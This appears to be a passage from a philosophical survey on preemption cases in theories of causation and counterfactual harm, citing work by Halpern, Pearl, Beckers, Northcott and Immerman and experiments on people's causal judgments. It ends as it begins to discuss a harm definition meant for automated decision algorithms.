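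That would be a discovery if SE stood for something we could find, such as the block in a soldier's brain that Lewis imagined. If SE stands only for the fact that the major's order is the one that counts, the model only returns the answer we put into it. Halpern and Pearl conceded that they could not discuss trumping "without being explicit as to how the trumping takes place".

Adding "retreat" has drawbacks too. Andreas and Günther observe that another theorist, Dmitri Gallow, has the officers order the soldiers to stay put instead, and they ask how anyone decides which unmentioned orders belong in the model. Adding "retreat" also doesn't help with the squad that responds only to "Fire!"

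### What may we hold fixed?

The idea of repeating the but-for test with something held fixed predates Halpern's definition. Hitchcock (2001) looked for a route of variables from cause to effect and held everything off the route fixed. Yablo (2002), in *De Facto Dependence*, proposed without using equations that effects depend on their causes "with the right things held fixed", and tried to specify which things those are.

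He needed a restriction because holding certain true facts fixed can make almost anything a cause. In his version of Field's bomb example, Billy plants the bomb under Suzy's chair, she notices it and leaves before it explodes, and her doctor later finds her in excellent health. If we hold fixed that the chair explodes, her good health depends on Billy's planting the bomb, since otherwise she would not have known to leave.

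Yablo answers that the bomb meets only an artificial need. The doctor's report needs everything it would have needed without the bomb, such as Suzy's taking her pills, and it needs the bomb as well. In the bottle case, holding Billy's miss fixed replaces one need with another. The shattering would have needed Billy's throw if Suzy hadn't thrown, but it actually needs hers and not his.

This is a good diagnosis of the bomb case, but Yablo also has to rank facts by how natural they are, and he puts off defining "natural". Andreas and Günther illustrate the danger with the fact that Suzy's rock is never far ahead of Billy's. If we hold that fixed and imagine Billy keeping his rock in his hand, her rock can't get near the bottle, so the shattering depends on his throw.

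A structural model avoids such facts because it lets us hold fixed only the variables it lists. But its early users also held variables fixed at values they didn't actually have, in order to count each of two simultaneous rocks as a cause. Eric Hiddleston showed in 2005 that this can identify false causes. In his example, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a man's coffee, and a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway. If we imagine that the assassin had gone ahead, the man's survival depends on the antidote, so the bodyguard's act counts as a cause of his survival even though he was never in danger.

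Halpern and Pearl published their first definition in 2001 and tightened it in 2005, after an example from Hopkins and Pearl showed that it allowed too many imagined circumstances. The modified definition holds variables fixed only at their actual values. It is stricter than both earlier definitions, since any part of a cause under it is a cause under both of them. But it still counts the bodyguard's antidote as part of the cause of the victim's survival. The victim would have died only with poison and without the antidote, so the equations have the same form as in overdetermination, and the cause is the assassin's change of heart and the antidote together.

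### A definition without causal models

Halpern and Pass use the same idea without requiring a causal model. They count A as a cause of B if both hold and there is some true statement C such that, if A had been false and C still true, B would have been false. A must also be minimal, as before. This definition works with any theory of counterfactuals, including Lewis's possible worlds, and covers causes that the older definition could not express, such as one event *or* another. Halpern and Pass prove that if C can only list the actual values of variables, the new definition agrees with the modified one in every causal model.

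The result then depends on which statements we allow as C. "Either Suzy's rock didn't hit or Billy's didn't" is true, because Billy's didn't. If we may hold it fixed, we can imagine that Billy doesn't throw and neither rock hits, which makes his throw a cause of the shattering. If we allow every either-or statement, anything that happened is a cause of anything else that happened. We can always hold fixed a statement like "either Billy threw or the bottle did not shatter" and then take away the throw, so that the bottle doesn't shatter.

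One of Halpern and Pass's examples matters for rules about harm. Bob is in a room with a ticking bomb that he could defuse by entering a secret 100-digit code. He runs away, and the bomb explodes. According to the modified definition, his running away caused the explosion, because he could have entered the right code instead. The new definition can take into account what he would have entered if he had stayed, so running away was a cause if he knew the code but not otherwise. That seems right for a 100-digit code, but Halpern and Pass think the modified definition's verdict is arguably better for a one-digit code, since Bob could at least have tried.

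The same feature explains why the major's order passed the but-for test. A single alternative, "retreat", would have changed what the soldiers did, and we never asked what he would have shouted if he had not shouted "Advance!"

### Seven definitions and a surgeon

Andreas and Günther think the whole approach is mistaken, because any version that solves preemption gives the wrong answer about switches and boulders. They start from a description that leaves open whether the cause and the effect occurred, instead of imagining that the cause was absent. They then add the cause and check whether the effect follows. For two rocks that hit at once, they leave open whether either throw or the shattering occurred. If they add Suzy's throw, the shattering follows. It also follows if they add Billy's throw instead, so each throw is a cause in its own right.

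The 2025 version of their account, which Beckers examines, also treats the assassins and the switch differently. With the assassins, we can leave out that B was ready and keep only that he didn't fire. That leaves open whether A fired and whether the dictator died, and adding A's shot settles both. With the switch, the equations alone guarantee that the train arrives whichever way the engineer sets the switch, so its arrival is never an open question for the flip to settle.

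They claim that their method also handles trumping, using only yes/no variables. It distinguishes "M, or S and not M" from "M or S", even though the two are true in the same cases. The first formula lists two ways an advance can happen, and only the major's way actually occurred. But "S, or M and not S" is also true in the same cases, and it gives priority to the sergeant. The modeller has to know who outranks whom to choose between these two priority formulas, and so has again built the story's answer into the model.

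Beckers's criticism is more general. Andreas and Günther have published seven definitions in seven papers and sorted them into three rival kinds: regularity theories, counterfactual theories and, most recently, "factual difference-making". Beckers proves that the latest definition is equivalent to one of their regularity theories and to a counterfactual theory that he constructs.

The second proof starts from their definition's requirement that the effect follow once we add the cause to the remembered facts. If the effect would also follow once we added the cause's absence, then it follows either way, so it follows from the remembered facts alone. Leaving the cause open and supposing it absent therefore always give the same answer about whether the effect already follows. This makes the definition equivalent to a counterfactual theory, so it can hardly be superior to all counterfactual theories.

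He also objects to how they use examples. In their early papers, the equations alone distinguished preemption from switches, and they criticised other theories for needing more than that. But a switch with an extra variable, such as one for a clear track, can have the same equations as the assassins case. Their recent definitions therefore add the condition that we may ignore a background fact only if it is deviant, for example because it violates a moral norm, as B's readiness to kill does.

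Beckers responds with a case in which a trainee surgeon operates on a gunshot victim and saves his life, while a supervisor stands ready to operate if the trainee loses her nerve. The equations are the same as in the assassins case, and surely the trainee saved the patient. But the supervisor is supposed to be ready, so the recent definitions do not allow us to ignore that readiness, and they imply that the trainee's operation did not cause the patient to survive.

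That is a serious objection to the condition about deviance. It also counts against any attempt to separate preemption from switches by what is normal or proper, since a backup can be normal or proper. Beckers also concludes that verdicts are weak evidence for a definition if their own defenders keep revising them. This point is weaker in the bottle case, where nobody has changed their verdict about Suzy.

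### Who chooses the variables?

Halpern wrote in 2015 that he knew of no convincing way to argue that a definition of causation is the right one, and that the best he could do was show that it is useful. Hitchcock says a good model must imply only true counterfactuals and contain enough variables to capture the essential structure of the case, but that beyond this, finding one is "more a matter of art than science". This does not trouble him, because he thinks the pattern of counterfactuals is objective and only our verdicts about who was responsible depend on our purposes.

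We can justify including BH without appealing to the verdict we want, because a camera could show that Billy's rock never touched the intact bottle. We have no similar justification for a variable for the sergeant's order taking effect unless someone finds what stops the order. But "include whatever a camera could show" can't be the general rule, because a camera could also show that the left-hand track was empty, and including that variable makes the engineer's flip count as a cause.

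Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, instead start from a time-ordered list of actions and look for the one that brought about the outcome. They prove that this agrees with a modified but-for test, which deletes the cause together with the actions it preempted. For the bottle, we would delete both Suzy's and Billy's throws. Since deleting both doesn't show which throw preempted the other, we have to get that from the list, and someone still has to decide what the list includes.

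The acts a no-harm rule forbids depend on which variables the model includes. Suppose the rule uses the modified definition, and you have shot a man whom seven other gunmen were stalking. Your model has three variables: your shooting him, the others' pursuing him, and his death. In this model, either your shot or their pursuit is enough to kill him, so your shot is only part of a cause, and a rule against causing death permits it. If an investigator adds a variable for whether one of the others shoots him, your shot is a cause and the rule forbids it. Both models are accurate about the events they include. We could extend the rule to parts of causes, so that it forbids your shot under the shorter model too, but under that model the seven gunmen would also be guilty of causing his death, though none of them fired.

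## What people judge when a backup was present

The case against the but-for test rests on judgments such as "Suzy broke the bottle." It therefore matters whether people outside philosophy share these judgments, and whether they share them in every case with a backup.

### Two balls and a gate

The clearest evidence comes from clips of colliding balls. In *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021) showed 41 people 32 clips in which a ball called E either goes through a gate or misses it. Two other balls, A and B, may affect the result. After watching each clip three times, participants rated how responsible A and B each were, on separate sliders from "not at all" to "very much".

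In one clip, A knocks E through the gate. B never touches E, but would have knocked E through if A had been absent. Almost all participants rated A close to the maximum and B at zero. They agreed much less about a clip in which B knocks A aside before A can stop E. Without B, E would have missed the gate, yet some participants gave B a high rating and others gave it a rating near zero.

Whether the first clip shows early or late preemption depends on what we count as the effect. B loses its chance when A knocks E away, a moment before E reaches the gate. If the effect is E going through the gate, this is early preemption, because B loses its chance before the effect happens. If the effect is E being knocked away, it is late preemption, as in the bottle example, because only the effect itself stops B.

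Gerstenberg and colleagues explain the ratings by asking several counterfactual questions about each ball:

- Would removing the ball have changed *whether* E went through?
- Would a tiny change in the ball's starting position have changed *how* E went through, meaning exactly when and where?
- Would the ball have been enough to produce the result without the other one?

The first question is the but-for test, and the second resembles Lewis's relation of influence. Across all 32 clips, a model using only the first question correlated with the average ratings at 0.61. Adding the second raised the correlation to 0.82, and adding the third raised it to 0.87.

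Even the full model predicts too little credit for the preempting ball. Each "yes" adds 25 to 32 points to a baseline of 11. In the preemption clip, A gets a "yes" to only the second and third questions, so its predicted score is at most about 68 out of 100. The model lowers A's score because E would have gone through anyway, but the participants hardly did.

The clips don't include trumping. Gerstenberg and colleagues note that their model would miss a trumping cause, and they suggest removing several candidate causes at once. That would show that the major and the sergeant together made a difference to the soldiers, but not which of them the soldiers obeyed.

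### When the ball was going in anyway

People followed the but-for test much more closely in an earlier experiment, which had only one candidate cause. Ball A hit ball B, and B either went through a gate or missed. Gerstenberg and colleagues made pairs of clips in which the balls moved the same way but the position of a brick differed. In one clip, the brick would have blocked B if A had not knocked B onto a new path to the gate. In the other, B would have gone in without A's help. Participants gave A a much lower causal rating in the second clip.

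One group judged what would have happened without A before giving causal ratings, and their average answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.92 in the group who judged causes first. That group gave A somewhat more credit when B would have gone in anyway, so asking about counterfactuals first may have pushed people towards the but-for test. But people also seem to think about counterfactuals without being told to. In a similar eye-tracking experiment, participants who had to judge causes looked along the path B would have taken without A.

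These results don't contradict those from the preemption clip. Here there was only one candidate cause, and B would have gone through the gate anyway on its original course, rather than because of a second ball. The railway switch case has the same structure and usually gets the same verdict. Similarly, when A knocked B away from the gate but the brick would have stopped it anyway, participants denied that A had prevented B from going through.

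A second object on its way can lower ratings too. Gerstenberg and colleagues describe experiments by Chang (2009) in which a person pushes a toy train, or opens a gate for it, and the train knocks down a house of cards. Sometimes another train is approaching from the other side. Participants gave the person higher ratings when the cards would otherwise have stayed up, and it made no difference whether the person had pushed the train or only opened the gate.

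### Poison, then a crash

In a story the psychologist David Mandel used in 2003, one assassin slips a criminal a slow poison. Before it can work, a second assassin runs the criminal's car off the road, and the criminal dies in the explosion. This is late preemption, because only his death stops the poison from killing him.

Mandel found that people's answers about causes differed from their answers about what would have changed the outcome. He proposed that people identify a cause by looking for something, such as the crash, that was enough to produce the actual result. When they imagine how things could have gone differently, they look for something that would have prevented that result, such as the man's giving up crime. Mandel and Spellman draw a similar contrast in *When Possibility Informs Reality*, saying that people thinking about causes focus on things that vary with the outcome.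 If this is right, people don't find causes by applying the but-for test.

Jiménez-Leal (2013), in *Causal Selection and Counterfactual Reasoning*, suspected that the wording of Mandel's questions had produced the difference. Mandel had asked for the causes of the man's death, but had asked how the story could change so that the "outcome" would be different. Jiménez-Leal repeated the study with matching questions, in experiments with 72, 44 and 41 students, and did not find Mandel's split. Barbara Spellman and colleagues had suggested that the order of the questions might explain the split, but neither Mandel nor Jiménez-Leal found an effect of order.

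His participants didn't give the philosophers' verdict either. In the first two experiments they listed causes and then rated each from 0 to 10. In the third they rated causes he supplied.

| | Crash | Poison | Life of crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share naming it as a cause (second experiment) | 78% | 73% | 46% |
| Mean causal rating (second experiment) | 7.7 | 5.5 | 8.3 |
| Mean causal rating (third experiment) | 6.0 | 6.1 | 7.9 |

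Most people called the crash a cause, but nearly as many said the same of the poison, which was supposed to be only a backup. In the third experiment, people called the crash and the poison causes equally often.

The story partly explains this. One participant wrote that without the poison the victim would have had better reflexes and could have driven away, so for that person the poison helped to cause the crash. Some participants also doubted that the poison was certain to kill. Participants in the second experiment put the chance of death at 76% with the poison alone and 97% with both the poison and the crash, so they thought the crash made death about 21 percentage points more likely. Readers may doubt that a backup would have worked even when the author stipulates that it would.

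Even so, people distinguished causing the death from making the difference to it. In the second experiment, participants rated the crash 7.7 as a cause, but only 3.4 for how well changing it would undo the death. In the first experiment, one participant wrote that the man might survive the crash and still die of poison in hospital minutes later.

Jiménez-Leal concludes that preemption cases are unsuitable for testing theories of how people select causes. That conclusion is fair for this story but less convincing for the colliding balls, where people could see what each ball did and almost all agreed.

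### Coupons, baseballs and wars

Robert Northcott, who still defends the but-for test, thinks philosophers have looked at too few cases. In *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*, he reports experiments with five stories. Around 40 people rated each story on a scale from 1 (strong agreement that the first event caused, enabled or prevented the result) to 7 (strong disagreement).

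| Story | What happened | What would have happened otherwise | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meteorites | A meteorite shatters a window | A second meteorite, just behind it, would have shattered the window | 2.24 |
| Soccer | A storm ends a match early, and John wins under the rules because he is far ahead | John would have won soon afterwards | 4.62 |
| War | Little attacks Big, and a war begins | Big, which was preparing to invade, would have started the war | 5.02 |
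| Hotel coupon | Fred hands back a drink coupon, and a new guest uses it | The receptionist would have given the guest another coupon | 5.59 |
| Baseball | A fielder catches a ball hit in the direction of the moon | The ball would have fallen to the ground without reaching the moon | 5.80 |

People agreed that the first meteorite caused the window to shatter. But they tended to deny that the storm caused John's victory, that Little's attack caused the war, that Fred enabled the guest to get a free drink, and that the fielder prevented the ball from reaching the moon. In those four cases, their judgments matched the but-for test.

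The difference between early and late preemption can't explain this. The meteorite and war stories both involve late preemption, yet people gave opposite verdicts on them. None of the five stories involves trumping.

Northcott argues that the stories have the same structure in every respect relevant to theories of causation. If so, any single theory must conflict with some firm judgements. But preemption is a special problem for the but-for test. If we can explain the judgement about the meteorites as an illusion, the test no longer faces its main counterexamples, whereas rival theories still have problems of their own.

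He suggests that the illusion might arise because backups are rare, so it is usually safe to call an event a cause if it is the kind that would produce the effect by itself. This habit misleads us when there is a backup, unless the story draws attention to how the effect was going to happen anyway. He would presumably say that this is why it seems obvious that Ann killed Oscar.

Northcott also tested which features of a story affect the ratings. The largest effect, almost 2.5 points, came from whether the story was about causing something or preventing it. People were also more likely to call the first event a cause when the story involved physical contact, and when they were asked whether the event "caused" the result rather than "enabled" it. He calls this evidence preliminary.

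### How strong is Northcott's case?

People most firmly denied causation in the baseball story, where the question was about preventing rather than causing, and in the coupon story, where it was about enabling. If the effect of switching from preventing to causing applied in full to the baseball story, its rating would fall from 5.80 to about 3.3, on the side of agreement. The questions in the other two stories were about causing, but those stories' average ratings of 4.62 and 5.02 are much closer to the neutral score of 4 than the meteorites' 2.24.

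The stories may also differ in a way that matters, because in some the backup is what normally happens. The hotel gives every guest a coupon, and balls always fall back to earth. Northcott considers a theory by Halpern and Hitchcock that accounts for normality, and he allows that it might match all five verdicts if they added a variable for the meteorites. His main objections are that the theory is complicated and that considerations of normality belong in psychology. But his own defence also needs a psychological theory, which he has only begun to develop.

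His explanation also fits poorly with the evidence about the poisoned man. If people credit a preempting cause because they overlook the backup, they should stop crediting the cause once they notice the backup. Jiménez-Leal's participants thought that changing the crash was a poor way to save the man, so they had noticed the backup, but they still rated the crash highly as a cause.

Northcott concedes that his results would look the same if the judgement about the meteorites were correct and the other four were illusions, which gives his critics their best reply. He rejects this reading because he thinks it doesn't fit any satisfactory theory of causation, whereas the but-for test fits the way scientists use controlled experiments to find out what difference a treatment makes. We also want to know about causes largely so that we can change things.

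That is a good reason to care about counterfactual dependence, but it doesn't show that causation is nothing more than dependence. A doctor can use dependence to choose a treatment and still ask which of two poisons killed a patient. Northcott describes the option of keeping a second concept for questions like the one about the poisons, and he says he isn't sure how to weigh that option against his own view. Keeping the second concept seems better, since it preserves everything scientists need and doesn't require us to deny that the meteorite broke the window.

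### One pill under two descriptions

We can avoid arguing about whether two stories have the same structure if people give conflicting verdicts about a single event. In *Why Your Causal Intuitions are Corrupt*, Clarke constructs such a case from two stories he tried out in informal surveys. One survey included 37 non-philosophers and 11 philosophers. On his scale, unlike Northcott's, 7 means strong agreement.

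In the first story, Anna takes an amber pill and a black pill and falls asleep at midnight. Each pill can put her to sleep, but the amber one blocks the black one. This is early preemption. As expected, the non-philosophers agreed that the amber pill caused her to fall asleep (mean 5.84) and disagreed that the black pill did (mean 1.57). The philosophers' means were similar, at 6.18 and 1.73.

In the second story, Jo eats a mint that contains both a stimulant and its antidote, and she falls asleep at midnight. The stimulant alone would have kept her awake, but she would also have fallen asleep without the mint. Like the boulder that makes the hiker duck, the mint both creates a threat and removes it. The non-philosophers denied that the mint caused her to fall asleep (mean 2.16).

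Clarke then supposes that Anna and Jo are the same woman and that the mint is the amber pill. The stimulant is what blocks the black pill, and the antidote is the amber pill's own sleeping drug. Both stories now accurately describe the same evening, though each leaves something out. People say that the amber pill caused her to fall asleep when given one story, and that it didn't when given the other.

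So no theory can accept both answers as final. This result is stronger than Northcott's, but it doesn't settle which answer to give up. We have good reason to give up the one about the mint. That story leaves out the black pill, so people will naturally assume that Jo would have fallen asleep without any drug. When they learn that a second drug was in place to put her to sleep, they have a reason to change their minds. The story about Anna leaves out only some of the chemistry of how the amber pill works.

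Clarke would ask for a principle for deciding which missing details should change our verdict. He argues that a reliable judge would already expect some unmentioned fact to play the same role as the black pill, and shouldn't care much whether it was a pill, an injection or a course of psychotherapy. He accepts that this step is open to question. It is also the weakest step in the argument, because whether a backup was waiting is what separates preemption from a case where the effect needed no help.

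### Two vandals

In Northcott's example, two vandals throw bricks at a window, and the first brick shatters it just before the second would have. In Northcott's view the first brick did not cause the window to shatter, though he grants that it seems strange to deny that the first vandal is morally responsible. He replies that responsibility often doesn't match causation, because it also depends on things like intentions and the risks people take. A no-harm rule that used Northcott's notion of cause would not cover the first vandal, so we would have to blame him under another rule.

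We could instead let "cause" in the rule mean whatever people ordinarily judge to be a cause. People would very probably say that the first vandal broke the window, but their verdicts might depend on the wording of the charge. Northcott's participants were much less willing to say that something prevented a result than that it caused one. So people might agree that Ann caused Oscar's death but hesitate to say that she prevented him from surviving, since Ben's poison would have killed him anyway.

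## The coach who chokes a player: preemption in philosophical accounts of harm

A no-harm rule could forbid leaving people worse off without mentioning causes. Many philosophers define harm this way. On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if and only if that person would have been better off had the event not occurred. In *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, Carlson argues against this view but calls it probably the most widely held.

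The account is simple and usually gives the right answer. Thieme's *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* gives the example of a student who has a painful vaccination. Without it she would have fallen ill and been worse off, so it benefited her overall, though it hurt. The account applies to earthquakes as well as to acts, and it explains how a painless death can harm someone by depriving them of a good future.

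But the account is the but-for test applied to well-being, and it fails in the same cases. Oscar would have been no better off without Ann's poison, so on this account she did not harm him.

### A backup in the same person

A basketball coach flies into a rage at a player and chokes him, crushing his windpipe. The coach has been learning to control his anger, so he is holding back. If he had not choked the player, he would have torn off the player's arms. The case is adapted from Alastair Norcross's original version, in which the victim is a philosopher.

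The account implies that the choking did the player no harm, since he would have been worse off without it. If benefit is defined as the reverse of harm, the choking even benefited him. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, quotes Ben Bradley's complaint that people could make their painful acts beneficial just by becoming lunatics who would otherwise do much worse. A rule against harm based on this account would have the same loophole.

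Ann's excuse depends on Ben, but the coach is his own backup. He never reaches for the player's arms, so the backup never starts, which makes the case closest to early preemption, like the assassin who holds fire. Unlike the dictator's death, which would have happened either way, the injury to the player's windpipe would not have happened without the choking. The choking therefore caused that injury even by the but-for test. A better test of causation won't fix the account, because what the choking caused plays no part in it.

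### Harming together

Neil Feit extends the account to groups of events, an idea he takes from Derek Parfit. When two bullets pierce a man's heart at once, neither shot harms him on the original account. Feit adds that the two shots together harm him, because he would have lived if nobody had fired. In *Plural harm* (2023), Carlson, Johansson and Risberg compare this to pearls that form a circle though no single pearl does.

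In the simplest version, a group of events harms someone if that person would have been better off had none of them occurred, and no smaller group within it meets that condition. The second requirement excludes irrelevant events, such as a blackbird singing nearby. Ann's and Ben's poisonings of Oscar meet both requirements, so together they harmed him.

The coach is harder to deal with, because only events that occurred can belong to a group, and he never tore off anyone's arms. There are two other events that we might try to group with the choking:

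- **His rage.** Without it he would have left the player alone. But then removing the rage is enough by itself, and the requirement of minimality drops the choking from the group.
- **His readiness to do worse.** Suppose he had formed a separate intention to tear off the player's arms unless he choked him. Without that intention he would still have choked the player, and without the choking he would have carried it out. If the player escapes injury only when we remove both, they form a harmful group.

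So the choking belongs to a harmful group of events only if the coach's readiness counts as a separate event. Even then, according to Hanna, Feit's account implies that the choking by itself is still beneficial.

As Carlson and colleagues describe it, Jedenheim Edling's *A new principle of plural harm* (2021) replaces minimality with the condition that the person would not have been better off if one event in the group, or in any part of it, had occurred without the others. Under this rule, the choking and the rage harm the player together, because he would still have been hurt if the coach had choked him without being enraged. But the rule also wrongly counts the rage and the doctor's treatment of the crushed windpipe as harming him together. The player would have been unhurt if neither had occurred, and if the doctor had treated a crushed windpipe and the coach had not been enraged, something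 else would have crushed it. Carlson and colleagues make the same kind of objection with a case in which someone slightly warms a murdered man's frozen corpse.

Their main objection is to a further step that both Feit and Jedenheim Edling take, which is to count a group made up of harmful groups as harmful too. A man with a terrible headache takes two painkillers. Either would have cured him, but together they also give him heartburn. Each pill harms him, since without it he would have been cured and had no heartburn, so by this step the pair harms him. But the pair also benefits him, since he would still have had the headache if he had taken neither pill, and neither pill individually benefits him. The pair would then be both good and bad for him overall, which is impossible.

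Without that step, the minimal rule has a different problem. Suppose two people each inject a man with a substance that is harmless on its own, and the mixture kills him. He would have lived if either injection had not been given, so each one harms him, and the pair is not minimal. The rule therefore implies that the injections do not harm him together, although they clearly do.

### Choosing a different comparison

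Norcross answered that the conversation determines which alternative we should compare an act with. In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman replies that the choking still seems harmful when the story makes explicit that the coach would otherwise have torn off the player's arms.

Hanna accepts the original account in many cases that involve a backup cause. If a man dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball would have killed him, Hanna thinks the heart attack harmed him in some respects but not overall, provided the cannonball would have hurt at least as much. He takes the same view when the backup is someone else's free act, so he would say that Ann did not harm Oscar overall.

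Hanna treats the coach differently, as long as the coach could have held back. He compares a free act with what would have happened if the agent had not freely performed an act of that type, and he classifies acts by the agent's most fundamental intention. The coach's most fundamental intention was to hurt the player, and his wish to restrain himself only affected how he did it. Without the intention to hurt, the coach would have left the player alone, so on this account the choking was harmful. But if the coach had so little control that he could only keep himself from doing worse by choking the player, Hanna accepts that the choking was beneficial.

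In Immerman's counterexample, the coach has the delusion that hitting people with a baseball bat makes them better people. If he had not meant to hurt the player, he would have tried to help him by hitting him with the bat, which would have been even worse. The well-meant beating is again a preempted backup, so Hanna's revised account implies that the choking did no harm.

Immerman therefore compares what people do with their doing nothing at all. If the coach had done nothing to the player, the player would have been fine, so the choking harmed him. This comparison also avoids the opposite mistake of finding harm where there is none. Suppose you cheer up a sad friend with kind words, and would otherwise have taken her out for a meal, which would have cheered her up more. The original account says your kind words harmed her. Immerman's says they didn't, because she would have been worse off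 if you had done nothing.

This proposal can give the wrong answer when someone does several things at once. In *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg (2025) describe a man who kicks someone hard while singing him a nice song. Suppose the kick costs the victim 10 units of well-being and the song gives him back 6. He is 4 units worse off than if the man had done nothing to him, so on Immerman's account the *song* harmed him. If we swap the numbers, he ends up 4 units better off, so on that account the kick did not harm him. The original account gets both cases right because it removes only the act being assessed and leaves the other in place.

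Johansson and Risberg also consider repairs. One is to ask what would have happened if the man had not sung or done anything else in its place. But if he was showing off that he could do two things at once, he would not have kicked either, and the song again counts as harmful. Another is to compare doing only the act in question with doing nothing. This wrongly counts each injection as harmful when someone injects two chemicals that are painful separately but very pleasant together. These objections are serious because people often do more than one thing at a time.

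Immerman's account also implies that Ann does no harm. He imagines a gangster who kills a politician, knowing that a rival will otherwise do it, and accepts that the killing does the politician no harm. He defends this with the case of a rescuer who pushes a pedestrian out of the way of one car and into the path of another. He doesn't think the rescuer harmed the pedestrian, because she would have died anyway. But the gangster case still seems different, and preemption is a problem largely because philosophers want to explain that difference.

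### Slapping someone you could have killed

Thieme thinks the original account fails because it compares what happened with the wrong alternatives. In his version of the coach's case, Jill punches Jack, a film star, and ruins his career. If she hadn't punched him, she would have shot him dead. Punching Jack was better for him than shooting him would have been, but *attacking* him was worse for him than leaving him alone.

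Thieme sorts the outcomes open to the agent into two classes to decide which alternatives matter. An outcome belongs in the better class if how the person fares in it is more like the best available outcome than the worst. An act harms the person overall if it guarantees an outcome in the worse class, and benefits them if it guarantees one in the better class. Being punched and being shot both damage Jack's life badly, so Thieme puts both in the worse class, and the punch counts as harmful. The same reasoning can apply to a choking that does lasting damage.

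The account has trouble with smaller injuries. Thieme describes an investor who can hold her position and keep a very good life, buy X and lose a little, or buy Y or Z and ruin her life. He says that buying X benefits her overall, because the result is more like the best outcome than the worst. If the coach slaps the player when he could have torn off his arms, the player's life is much more like his life without the slap than his life without arms, so by the same reasoning the slap benefits him. On this account, everything the coach could have done counts, whether or not he was tempted to do it, so almost anyone strong enough to kill someone could benefit them by slapping them.

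Thieme's account covers only the acts of a single agent, and he leaves its extension to cases like Ann and Ben for later work. In a separate paper, *Actualism and Joint Harm*, Thieme (2025) objects that the leading accounts hold fixed what an agent would otherwise freely choose to do. This objection identifies what is wrong with the coach's excuse, since the threat he points to is his own choice, but it doesn't help with Ann, who could not choose for Ben.

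### Causing a bad state

Causal accounts say that to harm someone is to cause them to be in a bad state. The choking caused a crushed windpipe, so it harmed the player, whatever the coach would have done otherwise. This is the most natural thing to say about the case, but defenders of causal accounts disagree about which states are bad. Johansson and Risberg list three answers in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*:

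- A state is bad if it is bad in itself. Pain qualifies, but it is unclear that being dead does, so a painless killing might not be a harm.
- A state is bad if the person is worse off in it than before. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a version of this view. But suppose a rescuer dislocates a pedestrian's shoulder while pulling her out of the path of a drunk driver. She is worse off than she was a moment earlier, yet Immerman plausibly says that the rescuer benefited her overall. To agree with him, we have to consider what the driver would have done to her.
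- A state is bad if the person would have been better off without it. Then it matters what the coach would have done if the choking had left no injury. If he would have gone on to tear off the player's arms, the crushed windpipe is not a bad state.

Causal accounts also need one of the repaired tests of causation, because otherwise they imply that Ann did no harm. Johansson and Risberg think the causal and counterfactual accounts are probably both false. With Carlson, they suggest that harming people means negatively affecting their well-being, and that counterfactuals alone can't capture this. Their suggestion fits our judgements about Ann and the coach, but it doesn't explain what it means to affect someone.

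### Is there a fact about what would have happened?

These objections all concern unusual cases. Wingårdh (2026) argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* that counterfactual accounts also get most ordinary cases wrong. He says that in most of these cases, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that the victim would not have been better off.

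Suppose a thief breaks a woman's arm on her way to work. If he hadn't, she would have caught her bus, and her day could have gone in countless ways, including a few in which a lorry hits the bus. If those outcomes were really possible, perhaps we can say only that she would *probably* have been better off without the injury. Peet and Pitcovski (2022) raise a related problem in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*. They argue that if physical processes are chancy, the standard approach to counterfactuals leaves it indeterminate whether any given event was terribly harmful or highly beneficial.

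Wingårdh's objection doesn't depend on a backup cause, and it also threatens Hanna's and Immerman's repairs, because both have to say how the player would have fared if the coach had left him alone. The objection also applies to accounts on which harm depends on whether the person would have been better off without a state that the event caused, including the third kind of causal account.

Adding probabilities to the but-for test doesn't solve the problem of preemption. A defender could say that an act harms people if they would probably have been better off without it. That seems a reasonable concession for a rule, since anyone trying to follow it has to rely on probabilities anyway. But the player would almost certainly have been worse off without the choking, so the revised test still doesn't count it as harm.

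### Three versions of the coach

The coach's case tests these accounts only against early preemption. The late and trumping versions below are new variations on Norcross's example, added for comparison.

In the late version, the coach grabs the player's throat with one hand while starting to swing an axe at his arm with the other. He stops the axe only when he sees that the player's windpipe is crushed. In the trumping version, the coach lives in Merlin's world, where only the first spell of the day takes effect. At noon he casts a spell to crush the player's windpipe, and at six he casts another to tear off the player's arms. At midnight the player's windpipe collapses. In both versions, the player would have been unhurt if the coach had taken neither action.

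On the original account, the choking, or the choking spell, was beneficial in every version. The minimal form of joint harm and Immerman's account have more varied results.

| Version | Which events harm the player together? | Which acts are worse than nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Early | None that include the choking, unless the coach's readiness counts as an event | The choking |
| Late | The choking and the axe swing | The choking and the axe swing |
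| Trumping | The two spells | Neither spell separately |

Joint harm does better in the new versions because the backup is something the coach actually did. But it puts the axe swing and the second spell in the harmful group, although neither hurt the player. Carlson and colleagues object to a similar result in a case where one man shoots another dead and a second gunman then hits the body. The second shot belongs to the harmful group because it would have been fatal without the first. Being in such a group therefore doesn't show who did the harm.

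Like the song, the axe swing wrongly counts as a harm on Immerman's account because the coach was doing something harmful at the same time. The spells raise a problem of timing because, as Johansson and Risberg report, Immerman compares an act with doing nothing during the same period. If the coach had done nothing at noon, his later spell would have torn off the player's arms, so the first spell was better for the player than doing nothing. If he had done nothing at six, the first spell would still have crushed the player's windpipe, so the second made no difference.

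Immerman could reply that we should consider both spells together, as he does when two killers work as a team. The pair is then harmful, but we again can't distinguish the spell that hurt the player from the one that didn't. The problem also arises without magic. Suppose that in the original case the choking lasts ten seconds, and that if the coach had done nothing during that time, he would have torn off the player's arms in the eleventh second. Then the choking was better for the player than the coach doing nothing, so on Immerman's account it no longer counts as a harm.

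## Stolen golf clubs: harm definitions written for automated decisions

Alice steals Bob's golf clubs. If she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses this case to test a definition of harm for algorithms that choose medical treatments or manage money. If the definition misses a harm, an algorithm that relies on it won't take that harm into account.

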